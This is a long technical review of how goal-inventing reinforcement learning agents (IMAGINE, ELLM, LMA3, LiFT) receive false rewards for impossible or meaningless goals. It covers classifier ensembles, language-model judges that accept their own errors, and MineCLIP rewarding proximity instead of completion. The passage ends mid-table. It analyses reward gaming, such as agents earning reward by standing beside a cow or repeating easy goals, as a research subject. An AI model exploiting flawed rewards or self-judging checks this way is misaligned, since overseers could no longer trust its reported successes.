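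The number of extra sentences would not explain the lost gain by itself. In the worked example, the low-quality version raises the number of unachievable candidates from about 12 to 15. With an error rate of 1%, the chance of a false match rises only from 11% to 14%. For false rewards to account for the lost gain, the classifier would have to be much worse on random strings than on sentences like "grow red lamp". That is plausible, but nobody has published the classifier's outputs.

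Replay could also have suffered even if the learned reward function had judged every goal correctly. With 80 random strings added to the list, the chance that "grow green tree" is among the 20 imagined candidates for a given step falls from about 15% to 9%. The agent may therefore water a tree and never train on that step with the right goal.

Another possible explanation is that the scenes differed. About three quarters of the standard method's imagined sentences begin with "grow", which prompts the partner to add a supply. Few random strings would begin that way, so agents in the low-quality version had a supply at hand less often, and plants cannot grow without water. An early version of the paper similarly argues that imagining goals increased described interactions because more "grow" targets led to more supplies, and so to more chances to grow animals.

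If this is right, impossible goals and meaningless goals had different effects. Trying to grow a lamp at least puts water in the room, and the agent's hand may pass a bush on the way. The low-quality version added only random strings, so its results mostly show how meaningless goals harm learning. They are only weak evidence of what would happen to an agent with many more well-formed impossible goals.

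A further experiment could separate these explanations. A researcher could reward imagined goals using Playground's own rules, which can determine whether an object grew, instead of the classifier's output, and leave everything else unchanged. Every unachievable goal would then earn zero reward. If the low-quality version recovered its gain, false rewards had caused the loss. If it didn't, the researcher could put a supply in every scene, whatever the target, to test the effect of the missing water.

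### When a failed attempt counts as exploration

Colas and colleagues see some value in the attempts to grow furniture. Their measure of exploration also counts interactions in which the agent brings food or water to furniture or to another supply. These achieve no goal, but they count because a person watching would recognise them as purposeful. Colas and colleagues compare them to a child trying to feed a doll. Only methods that imagined goals outside the held-back set scored higher on this measure, and the oracle gained nothing because it never tried to grow a door.

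There is a good argument for letting the agent practice on goals that may be impossible. An agent that has seen only animals grow has no more reason, at the start, to expect that it can grow a tree than that it can grow a lamp. It could find out by trying both. If a method had ruled out every goal that seemed doubtful, it would have ruled out the tree as well, and the agent would not have learned to water plants.

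The argument is weaker for the hundredth attempt than for the first, because a person who had watered a lamp ten times would have learned all they could from it. IMAGINE cannot give up on a goal. In a run of 100,000 episodes with goal invention starting after 6,000, the agent would make roughly 350 attempts at each imagined sentence if it picked among them evenly. It would spend about 19,000 episodes trying to grow furniture and supplies.

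Deliveries also count the same in this measure whatever the agent's reason for making them. An agent that takes water to a lamp because the classifier keeps rewarding it by mistake would score well on exploration, so a rise in this score is not evidence that the rewards were correct.

Attempts at impossible goals do unusually little harm in Playground, because nothing breaks and each episode starts with a new scene. The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Colas and colleagues agreed that the environment was "quite simplistic" and wanted a richer grammar and set of goals. In a richer language, word-swapping would probably produce many more nonsensical sentences, and the low-quality version might then be a better guide to the results than the standard one.

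### Dropping goals on which classifiers disagree

Colas and colleagues proposed a filter for bad goals but left it for future work. The agent would train several reward classifiers (an ensemble), run them all on the same recorded trajectories for each imagined goal, and drop goals on which their outputs often differed. The idea is that classifiers should agree about a meaningful new goal because they can generalize from related goals they have learned. A meaningless sentence gives them less to go on, so each might extrapolate differently.

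The goal "go left right" illustrates how this could work. Suppose three of five classifiers accept the right side of the room and the other two accept the left. Whichever side the hand is on, six of the ten pairs of classifiers disagree, so the goal would be dropped. For "grow green tree", all five should accept a tree that has grown and reject one that has not, so that goal would be kept.

It would be better to measure the classifiers' agreement only on trajectories that at least one of them accepts. If a goal is rarely achieved, the classifiers will all reject nearly every trajectory, and a simple average over all trajectories will make them look unanimous even if they disagree about every apparent success.

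Impossible goals are harder to catch. If all five classifiers classify "grow red lamp" correctly, they will output "no" every time, and the filter will keep the goal because they agree. The agent gets no false rewards from this goal but keeps wasting attempts on it. The agent could also drop any goal that no classifier has ever accepted, but early in training this would also remove "grow green tree" if no tree had grown yet.

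The filter fails more seriously when all the classifiers make the same wrong extrapolation. Suppose all five give too little weight to the word "lamp" and count a growing red cat as success. Because all five agree, the filter keeps the goal and the false rewards continue.

An ensemble helps less when its classifiers make the same errors. If three classifiers each wrongly accepted an impossible goal 5% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together about once in 8,000 checks. With identical errors, that would rise to once in 20, and the extra classifiers would add nothing. In IMAGINE, the classifiers would presumably share a design and learn from the same partner. Different random starting weights would make them differ somewhat, but they would all lack the same examples. The classifiers might also disagree on achievable goals. The single classifier's scores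 on held-back goals varied widely, and if that variation reflects differences between training runs, the filter would also discard goals worth practising.

Nobody appears to have published a test of this filter on invented language goals, but several papers have used related ideas for other purposes. Shortly before IMAGINE, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) used an ensemble of classifiers to estimate uncertainty about whether a step was good, unsafe or neutral. A person supplied the labels, whereas IMAGINE's partner never comments on a lamp. *MURAL* (2021) uses a different training method so that a single success classifier's output reflects its uncertainty, which gave an agent more useful rewards while it explored a maze. It addresses uncertainty about unfamiliar situations, not about the goal itself.

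*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with rewards from several noisy judges. Its method, which keeps the model's behaviour varied when the true reward is uncertain, handled the noise better than two cautious ways of combining the judges: taking the lowest reward and subtracting a penalty for disagreement. Penalising disagreement is therefore not always the best use of an ensemble, although this experiment did not involve deciding which goals to drop.

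*KnowRL* (2025) is a more direct warning about relying on agreement. It rewards a language model for agreement between its judgements of tasks it writes itself. During training, the model began to write tasks that were too simple or needlessly complex, with keywords and phrasing that made agreement more likely. The researchers had to filter out near-duplicates and tasks containing words such as "image" and "video", which a text-only model can easily recognise as infeasible. IMAGINE's word-swapping earns no reward for agreement, so it would not drift in this way, but an agent that learned to invent goals that pass the filter could.

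IMAGINE's direct successor, *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), used pretrained language models to judge success and relabel past attempts, instead of adopting the ensemble.

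## ELLM: rewarding only goals that match a caption of what happened

ELLM (Exploring with Large Language Models), an earlier system from the same year, uses a program instead of a judge. The program compares the goal with a caption of what the agent has just done and gives a reward if the two short texts are similar enough. In *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023) tested ELLM in a video game and a household simulator.

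Impossible goals should be harmless under this scheme, because no true caption will match "build a house" in a world without houses. This protection depends on how accurate the captions are and how closely a goal must match one.

### Two texts and a threshold

The game is Crafter, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft with 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe. It normally has a single "do" action whose effect depends on what the player is facing. Du and colleagues replaced this with pairs of verbs and nouns, which gave the agent 260 actions, many of them nonsensical, such as "drink furnace". A language model could then help by steering the agent away from the nonsensical ones.

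Each step of the game then goes as follows:

1. A program called the state captioner describes the objects in view, the player's inventory and the player's health.
2. A language model (Codex, from OpenAI) receives this description, a list of verbs and the question "What do you do?", and suggests several goals, such as "chop tree". The system drops any goal that the agent has already achieved in the same episode.
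3. The agent acts, and a transition captioner describes the step.
4. SentenceBERT, a network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, converts the caption and each goal, and the system measures how similar they are.

The measure is cosine similarity. For a caption c and a goal g,

similarity = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖),

where E is SentenceBERT's list of numbers. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The system takes the goal with the highest similarity. If that similarity exceeds a threshold, the agent receives it as its reward, and otherwise it receives nothing. The threshold is 0.99 with scripted captions, which amounts to asking for the same words, and 0.5 with the learned captions described below.

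An impossible suggestion wastes less time in ELLM than in IMAGINE, where a goal such as "grow red lamp" takes up a whole episode. ELLM's suggestions come in a list, so the agent can still earn a reward for any of the others. Some of Du and colleagues' agents never saw the list, and they explored about as well as those that did.

### A sword that passes for a house

A near match could still slip through. As an illustration, suppose the language model suggests "build house from wood", and the agent makes a sword, for which the caption is "build sword from wood". Suppose also that simple word counting replaces SentenceBERT, so that each sentence becomes a list with a 1 for every word it contains. The sentences have four words each and share three, so their similarity is

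3 / (√4 × √4) = 0.75.

The agent gets no reward with a threshold of 0.99, but with a threshold of 0.5 it gets three quarters of the full reward for a house that does not exist. SentenceBERT would give a different score, but shared words cause false matches there too, as they did with the learned captioner. A longer list of goals also raises the risk, because each goal is another chance of a false match.

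### What Codex suggested and what earned a reward

Du and colleagues sorted the suggested goals and the rewarded goals into four groups. They did this for their main prompt, which had seven example goals, and for a second prompt with two examples and much longer instructions.

| Kind of goal | Example | Suggested | Rewarded | Suggested, second prompt | Rewarded, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
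| Good | "chop tree" | 64.9% | 66.5% | 34.1% | 44.4% |
| Unsuited to the context | "mine stone" without a pickaxe | 13.6% | 1.1% | 21.0% | 0.8% |
| Against common sense | "make diamond" | 16.4% | 32.4% | 20.5% | 54.8% |
| Impossible in the game | "place lava" | 5.0% | 0% | 24.5% | 0% |

Impossible goals never earned a reward, even when they made up almost a quarter of the suggestions. The set-up more or less guarantees this, because the scripted transition captioner repeats the name of the action the agent chose and does not check what changed in the world. Du and colleagues give "make path", "make wood", "place lava" and "build a house" as examples of impossible goals. No caption could name any of these, because the game's action list has no "path", "lava" or plain "wood" among its nouns (only items such as "wood pickaxe") and no "build" among its verbs.

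"Make diamond" differs only in that both of its words are on the list. Players can collect diamonds in Crafter but cannot make them, so this goal is also impossible, yet the agent can earn a reward for it. Du and colleagues count an action as a success if the agent attempts it in front of the right object, so choosing "make diamond" while facing a diamond produces a perfectly matching caption even though no diamond is made. Similarly, an agent without a pickaxe can sometimes earn a reward for mining stone.

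How many of the rewards were false therefore depends on what counts as success. An agent that swings at a plant has arguably achieved "attack plant", another goal in the third row. Precision under the main prompt would be about 99% if all the rewards in that row were deserved and about 67% if none were. Under the second prompt, it would be only 44% if none were. These figures are not enough to calculate the false positive rate because they exclude attempts that earned no reward.

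Under the main prompt, the share of goals that go against common sense is also twice as high among the rewards as among the suggestions, probably because these goals are easy. For "mine grass", the agent needs only some grass to stand in front of, while for "attack skeleton" it has to find a skeleton.

The percentages seem to count a goal every time it came up, which makes the language model look better. When each goal is counted once, only 15 of the 51 suggested goals were good, as were 10 of the 21 that earned a reward. Nearly half of the 15 were examples copied from the prompt. The second prompt included an explicit instruction not to suggest impossible or undesirable actions, but it had fewer examples to copy, and the model suggested more of both.

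These rewards for nonsensical goals did surprisingly little damage. ELLM's agents unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents that sought only novelty unlocked fewer than three, including a version rewarded for any verb-noun pair, such as "drink tree". The second prompt did about as well as the first, although more than half of its rewards were for goals that defied common sense.

ELLM's rule of rewarding each goal only once per episode probably explains much of this. After an agent collects its reward for "make diamond", it has to pursue something else. When Du and colleagues removed the rule, the agents kept repeating a few easy goals. ELLM also doesn't use hindsight relabelling, so it doesn't search old trajectories for more false matches.

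An "oracle" that suggested only sensible goals and checked them exactly reached about nine achievements. False rewards may explain some of that gap, but Codex also never suggested making a wood pickaxe, which a player needs to mine stone.

### A captioner that makes mistakes

Outside a simulator, usually no program can report what the agent did, so Du and colleagues also trained a transition captioner on 847 descriptions written by people and 900 synthetic ones. The captioner uses GPT-2, a small language model, to write a sentence from the images before and after a step and the changes in the inventory and the objects in view. People word their captions differently from the script, with examples such as "You just stared at the sea." Du and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5 to allow for this variety.

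They then tested the rewards on recorded play by a skilled agent, with 27 to 100 examples of each achievement. For each achievement in the recordings, they checked which goals would have earned a reward. On average, the system missed 11% of the true achievements. Du and colleagues call the false positive rate "rather high" but give no average. The errors often involved achievements that share a word, such as "wood", "stone" or "collect".

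The results were worst for "chop grass." Chopping grass gives the player a sapling, and people described the sapling rather than the chopping, so the system missed this achievement every time. It was also very likely to reward "chop grass" when the agent chopped a tree. Every reward for "chop grass" in this test was therefore false, as it would be for an impossible goal, and an agent practising that goal would have learned to do something else, most likely to chop trees.

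The test covered only things that can happen in Crafter, so it doesn't show how often "build a house" would have earned a reward with the learned captioner. The zeros in the table above come from the scripted captioner.

Even with the learned captioner, the agents relied on the simulator to detect which actions had succeeded, and they received captions only for those steps. An agent could therefore be rewarded for the wrong achievement but not for a failed action. A robot in a real kitchen would have no such check, so its false positive rate could well be higher.

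Exploration got worse with the learned captioner, more so for ELLM than for the methods it was compared with. Du and colleagues still consider ELLM robust overall, based on three training runs. The experiment changed the captions and the threshold together and did not separate the effect of false rewards from that of missed rewards.

### True verdicts on bad goals

The errors were different in Housekeep, a household simulator where a robot has to tidy a room with five misplaced objects. The captions are accurate because the simulator reports where each object is. The errors came from the language model, which answers yes or no for every pairing of an object with a place. Across four rooms, it approved 6% to 12% of the wrong placements and rejected 12.5% to 50% of the right ones.

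If the language model approves a lamp in the sink, the robot earns a reward for putting one there. The goal is bad but it does match what happened, so a stricter comparison of texts would not help. These errors seem to have mattered, since the robot did much better during training in the two rooms where the model identified more of the right placements. Some of the apparent errors were matters of taste, such as a vase on the living-room table, which the model approved but the people whose judgements set the standard did not.

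### The nearest follow-up

The language models behind these figures date from 2021 and 2022, and newer methods now use ELLM as a baseline. Liu, Huan and colleagues (2025) report in *World Models with Hints of Large Language Models for Goal Achieving* that ELLM earned an average reward of 6.0 in Crafter, compared with 15.4 for their system, DLLM (Dreaming with Large Language Models).

DLLM also rewards goals that match a caption, with learned captions throughout and a threshold of 0.5. But its agent practises inside a world model, a network that predicts what would happen next. The network also predicts the caption, and the reward depends on that prediction, so a false match could come from a poor prediction as well as from similar wording.

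Liu and colleagues counted the suggested goals that are not feasible in any situation, a group that includes "make path":

| World | Language model | Goals that are never feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Crafter | GPT-3.5 | 8.26% |
| Crafter | GPT-4 | 10.78% |
| HomeGrid (a simulated house) | GPT-4 | 3.45% to 5.63% |
| Minecraft | GPT-4 | 0.53% |

The Minecraft figure comes from 5,120 hand-checked goals, of which about 27 were infeasible. Liu and colleagues attribute the goals' high quality to the amount of text about Minecraft in the model's training data. In Crafter, GPT-4 suggested more infeasible goals than GPT-3.5, yet its agents did slightly better, perhaps because more than twice as many of its goals were both within reach and not yet achieved. Du and colleagues' second prompt likewise produced a larger share of impossible suggestions without worse learning.

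Liu and colleagues did not report how many of the infeasible goals earned a reward. We would need that number to know whether the protection still works with learned captions and a loose threshold. Du and colleagues measured it only with scripted captions and a strict threshold.

### Goals that no caption mentions

Strict matching also excludes goals the agent could achieve. *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, which presents the LMA3 system, argues that ELLM can pursue only what its captioner can describe, and that building a captioner requires some knowledge of what the agent might do. ELLM also cannot reward a goal that can only be recognised from a series of steps, such as bringing an onion to the counter after opening and closing the dishwasher. LMA3 instead has a language model judge the whole trajectory.

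Du and colleagues ran into a similar limit. One of their test tasks was to plant two plants in a row, which they note no ELLM agent could have mastered beforehand because the state captioner has no way to describe a row. They also concede that in some environments, training a captioner might take more work than writing the reward function by hand.

ELLM may fail to reward "build a house" even when a player achieves it. Du and colleagues list the goal as impossible, but players in Crafter can place stones, and one who walls off a small square to keep zombies out has arguably built a house. The captions would only repeat "place stone", which would not match the goal.

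## LMA3: a language model as judge of goals it helped to invent

In LMA3 (Language Model Augmented Autotelic Agent), a language model judges each episode by reading its log, so any goal that can be stated in a sentence can earn a reward. The same model also supplies the goals. In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models*, this model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of ChatGPT from March 2023.

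The agent plays CookingWorld, a game in which all observations and actions are text. The usual objective in such games, according to the documentation for TextWorld's *The Cooking Game*, is to find the kitchen, read the cookbook, prepare the recipe and eat the meal. LMA3's agent gets no objective. Each episode lasts 25 actions and starts in the same kitchen, which has seven ingredients, four tools and seven pieces of furniture. The game is deterministic.

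### One model with three jobs

After a first episode of random actions, each episode goes as follows:

1. The agent picks a goal at random from those it has recorded as achieved. After 4,000 episodes, the language model takes over this job. It reads the previous episode's log and up to 60 recorded goals, then proposes a new, larger goal and two to four recorded goals that should lead to it.
2. The agent plays back the actions it has stored for each of these goals and fills the remaining time with random actions.
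3. Acting as relabeller, the language model lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, whatever it was trying to do, and gives the step at which it completed each one.
4. Acting as judge, the language model reads the log again and answers yes or no for the larger goal, its parts and every goal on the relabeller's list.
5. For each relabelled goal that passes, the agent stores the actions up to the step of completion. If it already has a sequence for that goal, it keeps the shorter one.

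The policy is therefore a list of goals with one action sequence for each. The researchers chose this crude method to make fewer calls to the language model, which still cost about $240 per 10,000-episode run.

The judge writes out its reasoning before it answers, and its prompt includes worked examples. One example rejects the goal "cook an omelet" as impossible because the game has no omelet, and another rejects the meaningless goal "do xx". IMAGINE's classifier had no training examples of either kind. The researchers did not measure how well the judge applies these two examples to other impossible or meaningless goals.

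### How an impossible goal gets into the list

IMAGINE produced impossible goals by swapping words. LMA3's simple goals instead begin as descriptions of something that supposedly happened, so an impossible one can enter the list only through a false positive, when the relabeller wrongly includes it and the judge wrongly accepts it.

One of the paper's examples of discovered goals, "aim to use all three types of potatoes in the dish", seems impossible. The hand-written goals about cutting cover all seven ingredients in the kitchen: a red potato, a yellow potato, three apples, cilantro and parsley. Only two of these are potatoes, so the agent can't achieve the goal unless "types" means something else, such as sliced, diced and chopped potatoes. This is an inference from the lists, and the researchers include the goal among those that the agent could learn to master.

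Each agent discovered about 9,000 distinct goals, and the researchers do not report how many of these were impossible. Counting the impossible ones would give a minimum number of false positives without checking the logs.

By contrast, the language model can propose an impossible larger goal without any earlier error. Such a goal wastes less practice than in IMAGINE, because an agent that tries to make an omelet still works through two to four simpler goals, most of which it can presumably achieve. But the agent can also reuse a larger goal as part of later ones, so a false success on the omelet could lead to further goals that depend on it.

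### Four errors in 44 failures

The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 100 trajectories, of which people had labeled 56 as successes and 44 as failures. The judge's false positive and false negative rates were both 9%, meaning it accepted about four of the failures and rejected about five of the successes.

The judge accepted 4 of 44 failures, which is too few errors to estimate its false positive rate precisely. The 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from roughly 4% to 21%. Narrowing it to about three percentage points on either side of 9% would require about 350 failures.

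The sample also wasn't restricted to impossible goals, and the researchers do not report how many of them it included. If five of the 44 failures involved impossible goals and the judge rejected all five, the interval for the false-positive rate on impossible goals would still reach 43%.

The false positive rate for impossible goals could be lower than 9%. A goal to make an omelet should be easy to reject if the log never mentions eggs. A goal to slice a potato is closer to being met, and so harder to reject, if the agent picked up the potato but didn't slice it. An impossible goal involving three types of potatoes may also be harder to reject than the omelet, because the judge has to detect that the third type does not exist.

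In this sample, about 51 of the judge's 55 success verdicts were correct, a precision of 93%. That figure depends on the agent having achieved a large share of the goals. If it had achieved only one in ten, the same error rates would give a precision of 53%. Precision could therefore be lower for the larger goals, which are harder to achieve.

### Asking the same model twice

The judge checks the relabeller's list because the relabeller might report things that did not happen. This check works only to the extent that the judge makes different mistakes from the relabeller. The same network processes the same log in both roles, so it may well make the same mistakes, although the prompts differ and the relabeller's settings make its answers more varied.

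Even the relabeller's prompt contains a false success. In one sample log, the player slices a bell pepper at step 52 and roasts an onion at step 53. The sample answer lists "cook an onion first then cut a bell pepper" as a goal the player achieved, which reverses the order. The judge's prompt has a better example, in which "move north, then move south" counts as a failure because the player never went south.

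Later experiments support the worry about using one model for both jobs. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on tasks such as mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models were biased towards accepting wrong answers that they or models from the same family had produced. Models that were better at solving the problems also tended to accept more of their own wrong answers.

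Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, found the same bias in all six models they tested on questions about medical images. The odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if it had produced that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. This happened although each check began in a fresh context and did not reveal which model had answered. Even when the models answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the original error or gave a compatible one in 79% of cases.

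At such odds, a judge that accepts 9% of another model's errors would accept roughly 19% to 46% of its own. If LMA3's relabeller lists ten goals, two of them false, and the judge accepts 91% of the true ones, about 5% to 11% of the goals it accepts would be false.

| Share of false labels that the judge accepts | False labels accepted per ten proposed | Share of accepted labels that are false |
|---|---|---|
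| 9% | 0.18 | 2% |
| 19% | 0.37 | 5% |
| 46% | 0.92 | 11% |

In every row, the check lowers the share of false labels from the initial 20%. But if the judge shares the relabeller's blind spots, the check might remove only about half of the false labels. The odds come from medical images, so the true figures for a text game could be quite different.

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) is the closest test of this safeguard. It relabels failed attempts by language-model agents at tasks on websites and with software tools. Three annotators reviewed samples of the relabelled goals that had passed the checks.

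| Who checks the new goal | Invalid goals, website tasks | Invalid goals, tool tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| The same model twice | 4.4% | 6.0% |
| Two different models | 2.9% | 4.0% |

A second check by the same model seems to help, but a check by a different model helps more. The samples were small, with the percentages for website tasks corresponding to about ten, six and four invalid goals. The order was the same for both kinds of task, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

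These percentages are shares of accepted goals, whereas LMA3's 9% is a share of failures. The comparable figure for LMA3 is about 7%, since four of its 55 success verdicts were false.

The choice of second model also matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make substantially more similar errors when they share a developer or a base architecture. Accurate models also tend to make similar errors, so using two better models would not necessarily make the second check more independent.

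Evidence from the game itself could be more independent than any second model. In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 proposed tasks in Minecraft and wrote programs to carry them out, while another instance of GPT-4 checked for success. Some of these tasks were impossible, such as crafting a copper sword. When a program tried to craft an "acacia axe", the game's interface returned an error indicating that no such item exists in Minecraft. The checker also received the agent's current state, including its inventory, so it could check whether the sword was there. After four failed rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

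### Why a short false success survives

LMA3 keeps the shortest sequence for each goal. This makes sense if every recorded success is real, because shorter sequences waste fewer actions. When some successes are false, the rule favours them, because sequences that fail to achieve a goal are usually shorter than those that achieve it.

The following example is inferred from the algorithm. To achieve the goal "slice the yellow potato", the agent must open the drawer, take the knife, take the potato and slice it.

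| Episode | What the agent does | Step credited as completion | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Slices the potato at step 4 | 4 | Four actions that work |
| 2 | Slices the potato at step 4 | 3 | Three actions that end with a whole potato |
| 3 | Slices the potato at step 4 | 4 | The same three actions, because four is longer |

In this example the agent sliced the potato in all three episodes, so a yes verdict was correct each time. The only mistake was a date one step too early. A test that compares only yes-or-no verdicts, like the one with 100 trajectories, would miss this error.

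The relabeller's prompt contains this mistake. In a sample log, the player takes a yellow potato at step 84 and slices it at step 85, but the sample answer puts "cut a yellow potato" at step 84. The judge's prompt gives the right step for a similar goal. The agent would avoid the error if it used the judge's step, but not if it ended the sequence at the relabeller's step.

Dates that are too late do little harm, because the resulting sequence still works and a shorter one will eventually replace it. Early dates and false successes stay on the list if they produce a shorter sequence than any real success. Even a low error rate can therefore do a lot of damage over a long run. If a goal had a 2% chance of getting a false, shorter sequence each time it came up, the chance that this would happen at least once in 50 occasions would be

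1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The agent might later replay the three actions and be judged to have failed. But the learning rule only adds sequences or replaces them with shorter ones, so this verdict would not restore the sequence that worked. Jin and colleagues found that errors also persisted when models received their own verdicts as feedback. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had again passed the check.

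For an impossible goal, the situation is worse, because no working sequence exists. Only another false success can replace the stored sequence.

These errors can also compound in larger goals. If 93% of stored sequences worked, in line with the judge's precision in the test, and errors were independent, all four parts of a larger goal would work about 75% of the time.

A simple fix would be to replay each new sequence before storing it, stop at its last action and ask the judge again. The log would then end with the agent holding a whole potato, which should make it easier for the judge to notice that the success was dated too early. This would require more calls to the language model, and it would not help if the judge accepted the same false success again.

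### Scores from the judge and scores from fixed rules

The researchers measured success in two ways, one of which used the language-model judge to score goals that agents had discovered. Writing a rule for each of thousands of goals would have been impractical, and some, such as "waste food", are hard to define at all. The researchers tested each agent on samples of 200 goals, including one sample of goals that no other agent had found.

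The discovered goals are on the list because this judge accepted them. In a deterministic game, an agent that replays a stored sequence produces the same observations as before, so if the judge wrongly accepted a log once, it may do so again. A high score could therefore mean either that the agent mastered its goals or that the judge repeated its mistakes. Adjusting the score for the 9% error rates would not fix this, because the goals in the test are not a random sample of goals.

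The second measure used 69 hand-written goals about opening, picking up, cutting, cooking and eating things, along with the game's recipe. Fixed rules determined whether an agent had achieved each one. Most versions of LMA3 learned to achieve a large fraction of these goals without receiving the list.

After training, the researchers used an oracle, a program that detects these 69 goals without error, to correct the labels on the action sequences in each agent's memory. The success rate of the full version of LMA3 then rose to 0.98 without further practice. A baseline agent trained on the 69 goals with the oracle from the start reached 1.00.

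The score of 0.98 is good evidence that LMA3's agents had done almost everything on the list at some point. It does not show that they had labelled these actions correctly, because the oracle supplied the labels. The researchers attribute the lower scores before this correction to the relabeller, which sometimes described other things the agent had done. Sequences that ended too early could also have lowered the scores. The oracle would have corrected for this too if the full sequence was stored under another name, such as "slice and fry the yellow potato".

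The baseline mastered practically all 69 goals, so none of them can be impossible. An agent with hundreds of impossible goals in its memory could therefore still have scored 0.98.

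## LiFT and SIMA 2: invented tasks in video games, judged from video

LMA3's judge could read a log of every action and its result. Most video games don't provide one, so a reward model for them has to judge from images alone.

In both LiFT (unsupervised Learning with Foundation models as Teachers) and Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, a language model invents tasks and a second model scores video of the attempts. LiFT's reward measures how well a clip matches a sentence, while SIMA 2's comes from Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which scores each video against a written rubric.

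### Forty proposals for Minecraft

*LiFT* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) starts its agent in 40 Minecraft situations, made up of eight set-ups, such as a sheep nearby and shears in hand, in five worlds each. The simulator lists the blocks and animals in front of the agent and the item it holds. Vicuna-13B, a small open language model, uses this list to propose one interesting task in fewer than five words. For a cow and a bucket, it might propose "milk a cow". It makes all its proposals before training starts, and they stay fixed.

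The prompt is the only safeguard against impossible tasks. It requires a task that the agent can learn in the given situation and that refers to one listed object. Nam and colleagues describe no later filtering.

They do print a sample set of 40 proposals, and anyone who knows Minecraft can check them. By my reader's-eye standard of the game's ordinary rules, at least four are impossible where they were proposed:

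- "shear sheep" and "shear a sheep", each proposed to an agent that holds a diamond sword and has no shears
- "drink water", proposed to an agent with empty hands, although players need a bottle to drink
- "water the cow/sheep", although animals in Minecraft don't drink.

Two more proposals, "watering plants" and "water the flower", are doubtful because poured water washes flowers and grass away. The prompt may have led to them, since its worked example lists "water the flower" among possible but less interesting tasks. Another five have no clear success condition: "explore" (twice), "observe", "observe plants" and an empty proposal, "(nothing)". Of these five, Nam and colleagues mention only the empty one.

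About 10% of the sampled tasks were impossible, or 15% counting the two doubtful ones. Training ran for 300 rounds with one attempt per task per round, for a total of 12,000 attempts. With this set of proposals, 1,200 of those attempts would have gone to the four impossible tasks.

### From similarity to reward

The reward comes from MineCLIP, a model introduced in *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Its training data were 640,000 short clips from YouTube videos of Minecraft, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. One network turns 16 video frames into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a sentence. Training makes the lists for a clip and its narration more similar, and those for mismatched pairs less similar. LiFT uses the cosine similarity between the list for the agent's latest 16 frames and the list for the task, the same measure that ELLM applies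 to two texts.

The raw similarity jumps about as the view changes, so Nam and colleagues borrowed a remedy from *Do Embodied Agents Dream of Pixelated Sheep* (2023), which presents an earlier Minecraft agent called DECKARD. They average the score over 50 steps and compute

payment = 0.005 × max(0, average score − 21).

A cosine never exceeds 1, so the score here must be scaled up, presumably to about 100 times the cosine. The agent receives the reward only when it is higher than at any earlier step of the attempt, so the agent can't keep collecting rewards by holding a good view.

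LiFT left out one part of DECKARD's scheme, a reward of 1 when the target item enters the agent's inventory. Without it, no part of LiFT's reward depends on whether the agent completed the task. LiFT also makes no yes-or-no judgment of success, so the closest equivalent to a false positive is a reward for a task the agent has not completed.

### Standing beside the cow

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the task is "milk a cow". The agent holds a bucket and walks towards a cow, and the average score climbs from 21 to 25 in 40 equal steps. Each step sets a new high, so each one earns a reward, and the rewards add up to about 0.41. The agent collects all of this without milking the cow, then stands beside it and does nothing.

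Milking the cow would add to the total only if it pushed the average score to another new high, which may not happen. Nam and colleagues found that MineCLIP's scores were generally high for behaviour related to the task but often did not peak at the moment that mattered most for success. In one of their two plotted examples, the agent received most of its reward for only part of the task.

They suspect two causes. YouTube narrators often explain an action well after it appears on screen, which misaligns the training pairs, and the training objective ignores the precise moment of success. A further explanation follows from the matching task itself. A model can usually match a clip of a cow with its narration, among others about zombies and oceans, just by recognising the cow, so it seldom has to tell milking a cow from standing next to one.

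In *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023) found that MineCLIP gives similarly high rewards whenever the target objects are in view, whatever the agent is doing. An agent trained with the official version of MineCLIP to hunt a chicken never learned to catch chickens and kept looking at the sky, which suggests that the sky earned a high reward.

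Rewarding presence is still useful when the task is possible, because an agent has to find a cow before it can milk one. Fan and colleagues' agent milked cows in 64.5% of attempts when it received both MineCLIP's score and a true success signal from the simulator, but never with the success signal alone. MineCLIP's score led the agent to the cow, and the success signal confirmed the milking. On an impossible task, the agent can't earn the success signal, so it is rewarded only for getting close.

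Jiang and colleagues' own model, CLIP4MC, ties reward more closely to distance. Its training treats some correct pairs as mismatches if the target looks small, so that the score rises as the agent approaches. In 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the correlation between the cow's apparent size and the reward was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the official MineCLIP. Success at hunting cows rose from 11.6% to 39.8%, and at hunting chickens from zero to 26.1%. But such a reward would presumably make matters worse for an agent told to shear a sheep with a sword, since it would rise as the agent got closer to the sheep.

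MineCLIP has done very well in one comparison with human judgement. Fan and colleagues had people collect 100 successes and 100 failures for each of four tasks, and the version of MineCLIP that LiFT uses reached F1 scores between 97.4% and 100%. Even the lowest score means at most about five false positives among the 100 failures. The tasks, all of them possible, were finding an ocean, finding a Nether portal (a gateway to another part of the game), digging a hole and laying carpet. The first two consist almost entirely of having the object in view, so a model that detects only presence would do well on them.

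### What LiFT's agents learned

Nam and colleagues tested the trained agents on eight tasks, including milking a cow, collecting logs and killing a spider, with 20 attempts at each. They judged success by the game's own criteria.

| Agent | Source of its training reward | Average success |
|---|---|---|
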